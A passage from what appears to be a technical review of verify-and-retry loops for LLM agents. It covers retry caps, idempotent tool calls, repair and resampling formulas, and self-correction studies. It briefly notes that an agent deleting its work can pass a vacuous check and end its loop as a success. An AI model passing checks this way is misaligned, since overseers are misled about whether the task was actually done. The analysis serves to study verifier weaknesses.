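Sometimes it makes sense to stop before the cap because the verifier is broken. Another attempt may fix the predictor's JSON if it doesn't parse, but no attempt can fix a schema file that doesn't parse. Both failures may produce the same error message, so Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish them by who was responsible for writing the file. Before they adopted this rule, 24 of their checkers treated a model's malformed output as a broken checker and ended runs that another attempt might have saved.

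### An agent that can abstain

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tested what happens when an agent can decline to answer. The agent used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions that require four linked facts, with two tools for searching and reading a set of 20 paragraphs. In the verified versions, code checked each answer for problems such as a missing result, a tool error or the wrong type of answer (a place for a "who" question). If an answer kept failing, the agent abstained and gave the reason.

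| Version | Runs | Right | Abstained or hit the step cap | Cut off by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Code checks, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Code checks and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Code checks, a planner and model judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The unverified agents never finished on their own. In half of their runs, a cap of 12 steps stopped them every time. In the other half, Afoud and Wu removed the cap, and the agents called the same tool repeatedly until they reached the provider's token limit.

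The contrast between zero and eight right answers is much weaker evidence than it looks. The ten questions were five questions run twice, and the verified agent's second run repeated its first exactly, so its result amounts to four out of five. The verified versions also had features unrelated to checking that the others lacked. One feature prevented the agent from running an identical tool call twice, which might have been enough to break the endless repetition. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this and plan to test the features separately.

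Planning made the verified agent much worse. Across all versions with code checks, 1 of 12 runs that followed a plan got the right answer, compared with 12 of 15 runs without a plan. This was partly because the 12-step cap, divided among four subtasks, left three steps for each, which was just enough to search, read and answer, but not to search again. It was also because a wrong answer to one subtask passed every check and caused errors in the next. Having a model judge the plans didn't help. It rejected all five it reviewed, usually because the plan couldn't guarantee what a search would find, an objection no new plan could have met.

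### Why a run that ends may still be wrong

The proof of termination does not cover whether an output is right, and *FAOPs* states that its limits do not guarantee success. A loop can even end early because a check passes when there is nothing to check, such as a search for errors in a file that no longer exists. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 such checks in their own catalogue of agent loops, after the code had passed review. An agent that deletes its work passes such a check on the first attempt, and the loop ends as a success.

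Thompson's sample code has a similar flaw. It loads the test functions for a piece of code but never calls them, so it would accept almost any program that loads. The experiments must have used a stricter check, since many runs failed.

Those experiments also show the limits of a cap when the model is weak. Thompson ran each of 13 small open models 50 times on each of three programming tasks. Tests checked each program, and the error messages went into the next prompt. The table shows some of the results.

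| Model and task | One attempt | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B, password checker | 0% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, memory cache | 48% | 98% |
| Yi-Coder 9B, template engine | 56% | 98% |
| Phi4-Mini 3.8B, memory cache | 60% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, memory cache | 0% | 0% |

"Success" means passing the same tests that controlled the loop, so a program with a fault that the tests miss would count as a success. Much of the gain may come from the extra attempts. A model with a 48% chance of success on each attempt would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts, even without seeing any error messages.

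The 66-point gain is different, because repeating a method with a 0% success rate would still give 0%. But the retry figures for that result look odd. A third of the runs failed, and if each had used at least three retries, the average over all runs would be above 1, but Thompson reports 0.84. Some runs may have stopped early for another reason, and until that is clear I would not put much weight on this gain, the largest one.

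Thompson also tried having the model write the tests first and then the code. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had passed the ready-made tests for the password checker in every run with retries, but it never passed the tests it wrote itself for a similar task. Thompson found that the model's tests were often wrong, for example requiring error messages in the wrong order, so correct code could fail them. The model then kept trying to pass a faulty test until the retry cap ended the run.

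### When repeating a tool call does harm

Repeating a tool call can have effects outside the system, unlike rewriting a prediction. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer. The service takes the money, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees a time-out. If the agent tries again, the customer pays twice. In the example loop, with three attempts per step and five plans, the customer could pay 15 times. A new plan may also repeat steps that succeeded under the old one, so even a payment that passed its check can happen again.

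Some actions, called idempotent, are safe to repeat. Looking up a parcel changes nothing, and setting its delivery date to 9 December twice has the same effect as setting it once. Postponing a delivery by a day is not idempotent, because two calls postpone it by two days. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* therefore proposes sorting steps by their side effects before allowing retries.

If an action is not naturally safe to repeat, the system usually sends an idempotency key, a label that identifies the request. If the same label arrives again, the server returns the earlier result without repeating the action. This works only if the server supports these keys and every retry uses the same one.

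*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) combines keys with a check before each retry. After an unclear reply, the system waits, then looks up whether the invoice exists with the right number and amount. If it does, the system reports success. If not, it repeats the call with the same key. If it can't tell, it checks again later. The check has to cover the whole result, because a call may have created the invoice but left out the amount.

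Their formula for the key includes the agent, the action, its contents and a time period. This looks risky to me because if a retry falls in the next period, or the model words the request slightly differently, the retry gets a new key and the server treats it as a new request. It would be safer to create the key once, when the plan first includes the action, and store it with the counters.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in a simulator they built, where tools sometimes timed out after acting, returned old data, completed only part of an action or ran into conflicting changes. An agent using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite had to either activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, or record an invoice. The comparison agent repeated failed calls immediately. Both agents could retry a call only once. Each agent ran 25 times on each of the two tasks at each of three fault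 levels, for a total of 300 runs.

| Task and fault level | Success: retry at once | Success: check first | Duplicates: retry at once | Duplicates: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
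| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Checking first reduced duplicates. The paper's text describes the reduction as significant in all six settings, but the results meet the usual 5% standard in only four. In the other two, the customer task at low and medium fault levels, 25 runs were too few to be sure.

At the high fault level, the checking agent had a 100% success rate on the customer task, although a fifth of its runs had duplicate effects. The paper's formal definition of success covers only the customer's status and activation date, not the number of welcome messages sent. Measuring only the final state would therefore miss most of the harm that retries do here.

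It is also unclear how much the keys contributed, because the comparison agent was instructed to omit them, so the two agents differed in both keys and checks. If the simulated tools had used the keys to reject repeats, a repeat with the same key could not have caused a duplicate. The remaining 20% therefore suggests that the tools ignored the keys or that the keys changed between attempts.

A separate test on the customer task compared agents with and without retries to see whether retrying helped. An agent that checked and never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and created duplicates in 20%. An agent that checked and then retried succeeded in about 72% and created duplicates in 28%. An agent that retried immediately succeeded in 58% and created duplicates in 42%. The difference between the two agents that checked could be due to chance, but there is no sign that retrying helped.

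The printed procedure also has an off-by-one error. With one retry allowed, it repeats the call, then leaves the loop and reports failure without reading the new reply. The experiment may have used different code, but a system that followed the printed procedure could charge the customer on the second attempt and then report that the payment had failed. The next plan might then charge the customer again.

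## When should another attempt help, according to the mathematics?

Another attempt should help if it turns more invalid outputs into valid ones than valid outputs into invalid ones. A perfect verifier guarantees this, because the system then never retries a valid output. If the verifier makes mistakes, resampling cannot raise the share of valid outputs above a fixed limit, however many attempts are allowed, and repair can leave fewer valid outputs than there were at the start. Short formulas show when each of these happens, but they rest on assumptions that real loops break, often making retries less useful than the formulas predict.

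### Resampling with a perfect verifier

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being valid, and a perfect verifier checks it. If the cap allows R retries after the first attempt, the system fails only when all R + 1 attempts are invalid, so

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)^(R + 1)

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.4, the chance of success within three retries is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87. The first retry raises the chance from 40% to 64%, the second to 78% and the third to 87%, so each retry adds less than the one before.

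Retries do much less for hard tasks. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of what happens when a model answers the same question many times, found problems for which 1% or fewer of the samples were right. At p = 0.01, three retries bring the chance of success to 4%, and reaching 50% takes 69 attempts.

A sound verifier that sometimes rejects valid outputs only wastes attempts. If ρ1 is the false rejection rate, the chance that an attempt is valid and passes the check falls from p to p(1 − ρ1). With p = 0.4 and ρ1 = 0.1, it falls to 0.36. Success within three retries then falls from 87% to 83%, and one more retry makes up the difference.

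### When the verifier accepts invalid outputs

False acceptances do more harm, because they end the loop with a wrong answer. Take the same example and let the verifier also accept 20% of invalid outputs. Of 100 attempts, 40 are valid and the verifier accepts 36 of them. The other 60 are invalid and it accepts 12. So 36 of the 48 accepted outputs are valid, or 75%. In general,

valid share of accepted outputs = p(1 − ρ1) / [p(1 − ρ1) + (1 − p)ρ0]

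The number of retries doesn't appear in this formula. Retrying raises the chance that the verifier accepts something, but an accepted output has the same 75% chance of being valid whichever attempt produced it. Multiplying the two chances together, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) does, gives the following results:

| The system returns | No retries | Three retries | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
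| A valid output | 36% | 70% | 75% |
| An invalid output | 12% | 23% | 25% |
| Nothing | 52% | 7% | 0% |

Lu and colleagues base their measure of verifier gain on the limit in the last column. Here the gain is 75% − 40% = 35 percentage points. Only a better predictor or a better verifier can raise the limit, but it hardly matters when false acceptances are rare and few attempts are allowed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that the loss from false acceptances is at most the number of attempts times the false acceptance rate. With four attempts and a rate of 1%, that is at most four percentage points.

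The ceiling can stop a weaker model from catching up with a better one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a benchmark's standard tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests on them. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

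### Repairing every output

A repair may fix an output or spoil it. Let Q be the share of outputs that are valid, and suppose the system repairs all of them. A valid output survives with probability 1 − β, where β is the damage rate, and an invalid one becomes valid with probability α, the repair rate. The new share is

Q′ = Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α

Subtracting Q gives the change:

Q′ − Q = (1 − Q)α − Qβ

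The first term counts the outputs that repair fixes and the second those it damages. They cancel out when

Q = α / (α + β)

A round of repair helps only if Q is below this value, which is called the fixed point. Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, which puts the fixed point at 67%. If validity starts at 40%, it rises to 56%, 62% and 65% over three rounds. If it starts at 70%, it falls to 68% in the first round, even though this repairer fixes invalid outputs twice as often as it damages valid ones.

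A good predictor leaves few errors to fix and many right answers to damage, which *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls a base-rate effect. If Q is the share of outputs that are valid, a repairer breaks even when its repair rate is Q/(1 − Q) times its damage rate. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives this multiple as 3 when 75% of outputs are valid and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a repairer that damages more than one in 19 valid outputs lowers the share of valid outputs even if it fixes every error.

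Reitich also gives real counts from a test in which Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again after reading worked solutions by the model Mistral. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. At these rates, the fixed point is 59%. When the roles were reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, with a fixed point of 93%.

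To work out α and β, a developer has to record whether each output was valid before and after the repair, because different pairs of rates can produce the same change in overall accuracy. In an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before correcting itself and 183 afterwards. Reitich shows that it may have fixed none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17.

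### One rule in several notations

At least four papers from 2025 and 2026 contain this rule. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use a "confidence level" (CL), the chance that a right answer stays right, and a "critique score" (CS), the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use an error correction rate (ECR) and an error introduction rate (EIR). Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, use a four-parameter model with α, β and the verifier's two error rates, ρ0 and ρ1, and apply the rule to b, the estimated chance that a particular output is valid.

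| Paper | Repair rate | Damage rate | Another round helps if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | CS | 1 − CL | Accuracy < CS / (1 − CL + CS) |
| Liu and Meng | ECR | EIR | ECR / EIR > accuracy / (1 − accuracy) |
| Wu and colleagues | α | β | b < α / (α + β) |
| Reitich | c | γ | c > γ × accuracy / (1 − accuracy) |

Replacing CS with α and CL with 1 − β turns the first condition into the third. The second and fourth conditions are the same except for their symbols. Multiplying out the fractions in the second gives ECR × (1 − accuracy) > EIR × accuracy, which means that the round must fix more outputs than it damages.

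### Yang and colleagues' theory and its fit to data

If α and β stay the same in every round, the formula also predicts the whole course of the loop:

Qₜ = Q* + (1 − α − β)ᵗ × (Q₀ − Q*)

Here Q₀ is the starting validity, Qₜ is the validity after t rounds, and Q* is the fixed point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the fixed point by 1 − α − β, or 0.4 in the earlier example. Q*, which Yang and colleagues call an upper bound, is one only for loops that start below it. A loop that starts above it falls towards it. Yang and colleagues show this with Llama 3 8B on school arithmetic, where adding "Are you sure?" to the prompt made the model abandon right answers and its accuracy declined towards a lower fixed point.

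They tested the theory on eight models and eight datasets, though not in every combination. The model answered each question, then received the question again with its latest answer, for five rounds. They estimated CL and CS from the first correction alone and used them to predict the rest of the curve. They judged the fit from plots, where the predicted and measured curves lie close together.

A more convincing test gave Llama 3 8B chosen mixes of right and wrong answers to correct, so that the starting accuracy was 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. On all three datasets tested, the six accuracy curves converged to the same value, as the formula requires.

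Some models converge too slowly for five rounds to test their ceiling. On school arithmetic, each round multiplied the remaining distance to the fixed point by 0.596 for Llama 3 8B and by 0.955 for Qwen2.5-7B. The formula therefore predicts that after five rounds Llama has 8% of the distance left and Qwen has 79%. The set-up also makes constant rates more likely, because the model saw only the same question and its latest answer each time. A loop that adds error messages and old drafts to the prompt changes the repairer's task in every round. Yang and colleagues tested only intrinsic self-correction and left loops with outside feedback to later work.

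Their theory includes the resampling formula as a special case. If a perfect verifier keeps every valid output unchanged, β is zero and the fixed point is 100%. If each repair of an invalid output is also only as likely to succeed as a fresh attempt, α equals p, and the success rate after R rounds is 1 − (1 − p)^(R + 1), as in the resampling formula.

### Repairing only what the verifier rejects

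Most loops repair an output only after the verifier rejects it. An invalid output then has to pass through two steps to become valid: the verifier must reject it, with probability 1 − ρ0, and the repair must work, with probability α. A valid output comes to harm only if the verifier wrongly rejects it, with probability ρ1, and the repair then damages it, with probability β. The change after one round is therefore

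(1 − Q)(1 − ρ0)α − Qρ1β

The table works through two loops that both start with 70 valid outputs out of 100.

| | Loop A | Loop B |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate α, damage rate β | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| False acceptance ρ0, false rejection ρ1 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Invalid outputs rejected, of 30 | 24 | 15 |
| Of these, fixed | 9.6 | 3 |
| Valid outputs rejected, of 70 | 7 | 35 |
| Of these, damaged | 1.4 | 21 |
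| Valid outputs after one round | 78.2 | 52 |

Loop A gains 8.2 points and loop B loses 18. Loop A uses the repairer that lost two points when it repaired every output, so the loop's gain comes entirely from the verifier, which sends back mostly invalid outputs. Loop B's verifier has a discrimination J of zero, meaning it sends back valid and invalid outputs at the same rate. Repairing every output would have lowered loop B's score by 36 points, and the verifier halves that loss only because it halves the number of repairs.

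The fixed-point rule still holds if we apply it only to the rejected outputs rather than to all outputs. In loop A, 7 of the 31 rejected outputs are valid, or 23%, which is below the repairer's fixed point of 67%. In loop B, 35 of the 50 rejected outputs are valid, or 70%, which is above the fixed point of 25%. A developer can estimate the percentage of rejected outputs that are valid by checking a sample of them by hand.

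Each additional round of repair improves loop A less than the one before. If accepted outputs leave the loop, validity rises from 70% to 78.2%, 83.0% and 85.4% over three rounds, and can't exceed 87.7% with any number of rounds. Most of the remaining errors are false acceptances, which the loop doesn't recheck.

In one measured case, the gain was about what the formula predicts. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), the small model Qwen 2.5 7B answered 58.5% of 3,500 trivia questions correctly. When asked to check its answers, it detected 49.6% of its errors, and 27.4% of the wrong answers it changed became right. If it had changed every wrong answer it detected, the formula's first term, which is the gain before subtracting any damage, would be 0.415 × 0.496 × 0.274, or 5.6 points. The measured gain was 4.7 points.

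### Repair or a fresh attempt?

The same formula covers resampling. A fresh attempt turns an invalid output into a valid one with probability p and replaces a valid one with an invalid one with probability 1 − p. Putting α = p, β = 1 − p and Q = p into the formula gives

change from one round of resampling = p(1 − p)J

When the verifier is useless (J = 0), resampling wastes money but doesn't lower the success rate, while repair can lower it a lot, as in loop B. With loop A's verifier (J = 0.7), resampling gains 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 14.7 points, compared with 8.2 from repair. Resampling gains more because a fresh attempt succeeds 70% of the time and the repairer only 40%.

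But rejected outputs tend to come from the harder tasks, on which a fresh attempt would succeed less often than 70%. A fair comparison therefore tests repair and resampling on the same rejected tasks. Some repairs also succeed by chance. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) notes that on a question with four choices, a model that learns its answer was wrong and guesses among the other three will be right 33.3% of the time. A repair rate of a third on such questions therefore does not show that the model understood its mistake.

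### How acceptance can rise while validity falls

Developers usually can't see whether outputs are valid, only how often the verifier accepts them. A common measure is the share of requests accepted by the end of the run, which can't fall as the cap rises. Suppose loop B handles 200 requests. Its verifier first accepts 100 outputs, of which 70 are valid. The system repairs the other 100, and 34 of them are then valid. The verifier accepts 50 of these repaired outputs, of which 17 are valid. Acceptance has risen from 50% to 75% of requests, while the valid share of accepted outputs has fallen from 70% to 58%.

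Wu and colleagues look instead at the rate at which the verifier would accept all the current outputs if it checked them again. It accepts valid outputs at a rate of 1 − ρ1 and invalid ones at a rate of ρ0, so

acceptance = Q(1 − ρ1) + (1 − Q)ρ0 = ρ0 + J × Q

Acceptance can rise while validity (Q) falls only if J is negative or the verifier's error rates change. The paper also gives a low J as a possible cause, but by its own formula, if J is positive and the error rates stay constant, acceptance must fall whenever validity does. That fall is easy to miss when J is low. With a J of 0.1, a ten-point fall in validity lowers acceptance by only one point.

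The verifier's error rates can change if repair makes wrong answers more convincing. In loop B, validity falls from 70% to 52% after one round. If the false acceptance rate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in that round, the share of answers accepted rises from 50% to 60%.

Wu and colleagues describe one answer to which this happened. They deliberately gave the repairer a corrupted copy of a problem, with "every 10 minutes" changed to "every 17 minutes", while the verifier kept the original. The first answer, 75 dollars, was right, but the verifier accepted it in only four of eight votes. The repairer changed it to 40 dollars, which the verifier accepted in six of eight.

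### What the formulas assume

The formulas treat errors as independent, but a mistake on one attempt often recurs on the next. If the verifier misreads the van timetable, it may reject the right delivery date every time the predictor offers it, and the loop will reach its cap. Extra votes can't remove errors that all the verifiers share, and *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) shows that such errors put a lower limit on the fraction of outputs that stay wrong and undetected.

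The repair rate usually doesn't stay constant either. In a favourable test by Wu and colleagues, it fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth, presumably because the early rounds fixed the easy errors. If the first-round rates had held, validity would have risen from 74% to 94% over five rounds, but it reached only 87.5%. In the test with corrupted problems, validity would have settled at about 29% if the first-round rates had held, but it fell to 11.6% after five rounds.

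How fast the repair rate falls seems to depend on the kinds of mistakes a model makes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude reached 68% and 61% by the third. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation errors, which a second look can catch, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* found almost no gain after the first revision in any of the set-ups it ran for up to five rounds.

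The damage rate can also jump when the prompt changes. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the prompt also included help written by Mistral, it broke 100. A loop that adds notes to the prompt after each failure may also change β, so a developer can't assume that rates measured in the first round apply to the third.

Finally, the formulas assume that every task is equally hard. When tasks differ, using the average p always overstates what retries achieve. Suppose half the parcels are easy, with an 80% chance of a valid prediction, and half are impossible because the tracking data is wrong. The average p is still 0.4, but with a perfect verifier three retries bring success to only 50%, compared with 87% if every parcel had a p of 0.4.

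An imperfect verifier makes this worse, because easy tasks leave the loop early, while each retry of an impossible task is another chance to accept a wrong answer. The table uses the earlier verifier, with a false acceptance rate of 0.2 and a false rejection rate of 0.1.

| Accepted on attempt | Valid share if all tasks are equally hard | Valid share if half are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
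| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 24% |
| 4 | 75% | 9% |

If a wrong date costs the shop as much as a right one earns it, the second attempt in the mixed case roughly breaks even and the third loses money. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs. When they applied a penalty for each faulty program that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even though they treated computing as free. When the penalty for a faulty program exceeded the value of a good one, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero.

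Something similar seems to apply to repair. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on programming and found that whether a program recovers depends overwhelmingly on the task. One remedy is to measure the rates separately for each kind of task. In Reitich's arithmetic experiment, where Mistral read Llama's solutions, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points when the mix of easy and hard problems stayed the same. The average error rose to 7.1 points when the test contained only one level of difficulty, and using separate rates for each level cut it to 3.8. That worked because the problems came with known difficulty levels. Reitich also tried six features of ordinary school arithmetic questions, including length and number of sentences, but none separated the questions clearly enough to give a reliable rule for when to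 retry.

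## Does a model improve its answers by checking itself?

When a model checks its own work without outside information, its accuracy usually rises or falls only slightly. The clearest gains come on puzzles whose answers can be checked with a simple routine. Several of the larger gains in published tests probably came from something other than self-checking, such as a weak first prompt or a first answer that the scoring program couldn't read. Models that reason at length before answering have less to gain because they already check their work on the first attempt.

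### The first claims and the reply

Madaan and colleagues (2023) reported that Self-Refine, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers, raised the score on CommonGen-Hard from 44% to 67%. The task is to write a text that includes a long list of given words. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the revision prompts explained this task better than the first prompt did. When they reran the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

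Other early gains had relied on an answer key. In tests of Reflexion and of RCI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer, the system stopped revising as soon as the answer matched the key, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran such tests with and without the key on school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday life (CommonsenseQA), and HotpotQA without a search tool. The table gives the percentage of right answers, with at most two rounds of revision.

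| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

When models checked their own answers without the answer key, every score fell. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy on the two larger tests with each of three review prompts.

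Guessing could explain much of the largest gain with the answer key, which was on CommonsenseQA. Each question has five choices, so a model that guesses among the remaining choices each time its answer is marked wrong will fix, on average, half its errors in two rounds. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it actually reached.

The extra calls could also have been more useful in a majority vote. One round of self-correction takes three calls, one each to answer, review and revise. A majority vote among three separate answers raised the score of another version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5% on the same arithmetic test.

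Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024 and found no study in which a model corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback that it wrote when prompted. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training, or on tasks with an unusually convenient structure. For example, some tasks have answers that the model can check in parts, such as a list of ten towns. Of these three conditions, only the structure of the task can help a frozen model working alone.

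These results are out of date because companies have replaced the models several times. But the problems Huang and colleagues found in the early tests, especially weak first prompts, also affect studies from 2025 and 2026.

### Gains over a weak first attempt

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, which compares eleven correction methods on seven sets of questions. Four of the methods use no outside information: RCI, Self-Refine, Reflexion without its tools, and CoVe, in which the model writes and answers questions about its own draft. The table gives the change in percentage points from a plain prompt, averaged over several models. The chain-of-thought row is a baseline where the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, with no correction.

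| Method | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | AQUA | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +2.5 | −1.9 | −2.0 | +5.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −12.6 |
| RCI | −1.1 | −3.7 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +5.9 | −0.2 | −5.3 |
| CoVe | +2.3 | −1.4 | +18.9 | +5.8 | +9.9 | +4.2 | +4.3 |
| Self-Refine | +4.7 | +1.1 | +22.1 | +5.3 | +8.2 | +6.7 | – |
| Reflexion, no tools | −11.2 | −16.1 | +0.7 | −18.8 | −12.9 | −10.1 | – |

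On school arithmetic, asking for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) helped about as much as the best self-correction methods. The models scored 92.0% with chain of thought, 92.2% with CoVe and 91.7% with Self-Refine, so revision may have helped only because it gave the models room to reason. Chain of thought beat the plain prompt on only two of the seven datasets and did much worse on HumanEval, a programming test, so Tie and colleagues' table does not support their claim that it is competitive in general.

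The biggest gains, on GPQA, are the least convincing. Its graduate-level science questions normally have four choices, so guessing should score 25%. With the plain prompt, the models averaged 18.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B got 7.5%. Scores this far below chance suggest that many first answers were incomplete or in a format that was not scored correctly. Some of the 22-point gain from Self-Refine may therefore come from a second chance to state an answer clearly.

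Self-correction also used more computation. On 150 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, the plain prompt used 791 tokens per problem and got 68.5% right. Chain of thought used 1,804 tokens and got 69.5%, and CoVe used 2,019 and got 75.0%. CoVe's lead over the plain prompt is about ten problems, which could be due to chance. Reflexion without tools scored four points above the plain prompt in this comparison but ten points below it on MATH in the main results. Correction also generally took longer than either baseline, and DeepSeek-V3, which the paper classes as a reasoning model, took notably longer than the ordinary models.

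The first prompt may also have held the models back in a more recent study. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on six benchmarks. On one of these, a collection of 23 difficult tasks called BIG-Bench Extra Hard, each model answered, criticised its answer and then revised it. DeepSeek V3.1's score on the questions without answer choices rose from 35.3% to 47.0%, and the other four models improved too. But the first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt invited it to reason before answering. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompt contained no new facts about the task, but the extra reasoning could still have raised the scores, and a better first prompt might have achieved that gain in one call.

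### A second chance to be readable

An experiment can record a successful self-correction even when the model's answer has not changed. Suppose a model works out that a parcel will arrive on 9 December, but reaches its length limit before writing the line that the scoring program checks. The program marks the answer wrong. When asked to review its work, the model writes "9 December" in the right place, and the program marks it correct.

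Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how often this happens by dividing the change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = change in content + answers recovered − answers lost

The change in content covers only cases where both answers are readable. An answer is "recovered" if the first version was unreadable and the revision is right, and "lost" if the first version was right and the revision is unreadable. All three figures are shares of the whole test.

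The main experiment used small open models, from 0.8 to 12 billion parameters, in 29 combinations of model and test. In the 12 combinations with a meaningful share of unreadable first answers, format affected the results more than content did and could even reverse them. With prompts that often led to cut-off revisions, self-correction seemed to do harm. With better prompts and more room for output, the remaining unreadable answers were mostly first answers, and self-correction seemed to help the same models on the same tests. The change in content was small both times.

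To test whether format caused the apparent gains and losses, Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning that the models had already written and used masking to force a readable final answer after it. If format was the cause, the total change should move towards the change in content. Across 14 combinations, forcing an answer closed a median of 71% of the gap between them. A noticeable gap remained in the two combinations with the largest effects, so format probably doesn't explain everything. A forced answer may also differ from the one the model would otherwise have given.

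The pattern was stronger in two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Their accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points in five tests, and the net change in content was exactly zero in all five. These results are less reliable because at least a fifth of the first answers were unreadable and some tests were incomplete. Some of the unreadable answers may have been wrong, in which case the revision fixed a real error.

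A pipeline with a format check would already catch most of these cases without asking the model whether it had made a mistake. The finding also casts doubt on other studies of self-correction, because most report only the total change in accuracy.

### Accurate models have more to lose

The break-even rule implies that a model that is usually right will lose accuracy unless it very rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one. Liu and Meng tested this on school arithmetic, harder mathematics and yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. Of their seven models, o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points from repeated self-correction, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed the same. GPT-5 and the remaining models lost accuracy. The models that avoided a loss were those that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones.

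GPT-4o-mini did worse. It spoiled only about 2% of its right answers, but this added up over several rounds to a loss of 6.2 points. Liu and Meng then changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer before revising it. The damage rate fell to zero, and the loss became a gain of 0.2 points. Nearly all of this improvement came from avoiding the loss, which returning every first answer unchanged would also have done, with no extra computation. Liu and Meng similarly conclude that prompting can prevent damage but that real gains need a higher repair rate, which probably takes training.

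In a similar case from CorrectBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with CoVe fixed 52.1% of its wrong answers on HotpotQA and made 6.7% of its right ones wrong. Because 88.3% of Claude's first answers were right, CoVe would gain only 0.2 points at these rates, which Tie and colleagues present as a high correction rate with little misjudgement. The same calculation gives a gain of 0.2 points on AQUA, a set of algebra questions, and 19 points on GPQA, where 32.3% of Claude's first answers were right.

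Stronger models may also fix a smaller share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a study of 500 arithmetic problems, Yin Li had three older models revise their wrong answers once without help.

| Model | First answers right | Errors fixed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 22–37% |
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 6–35% |

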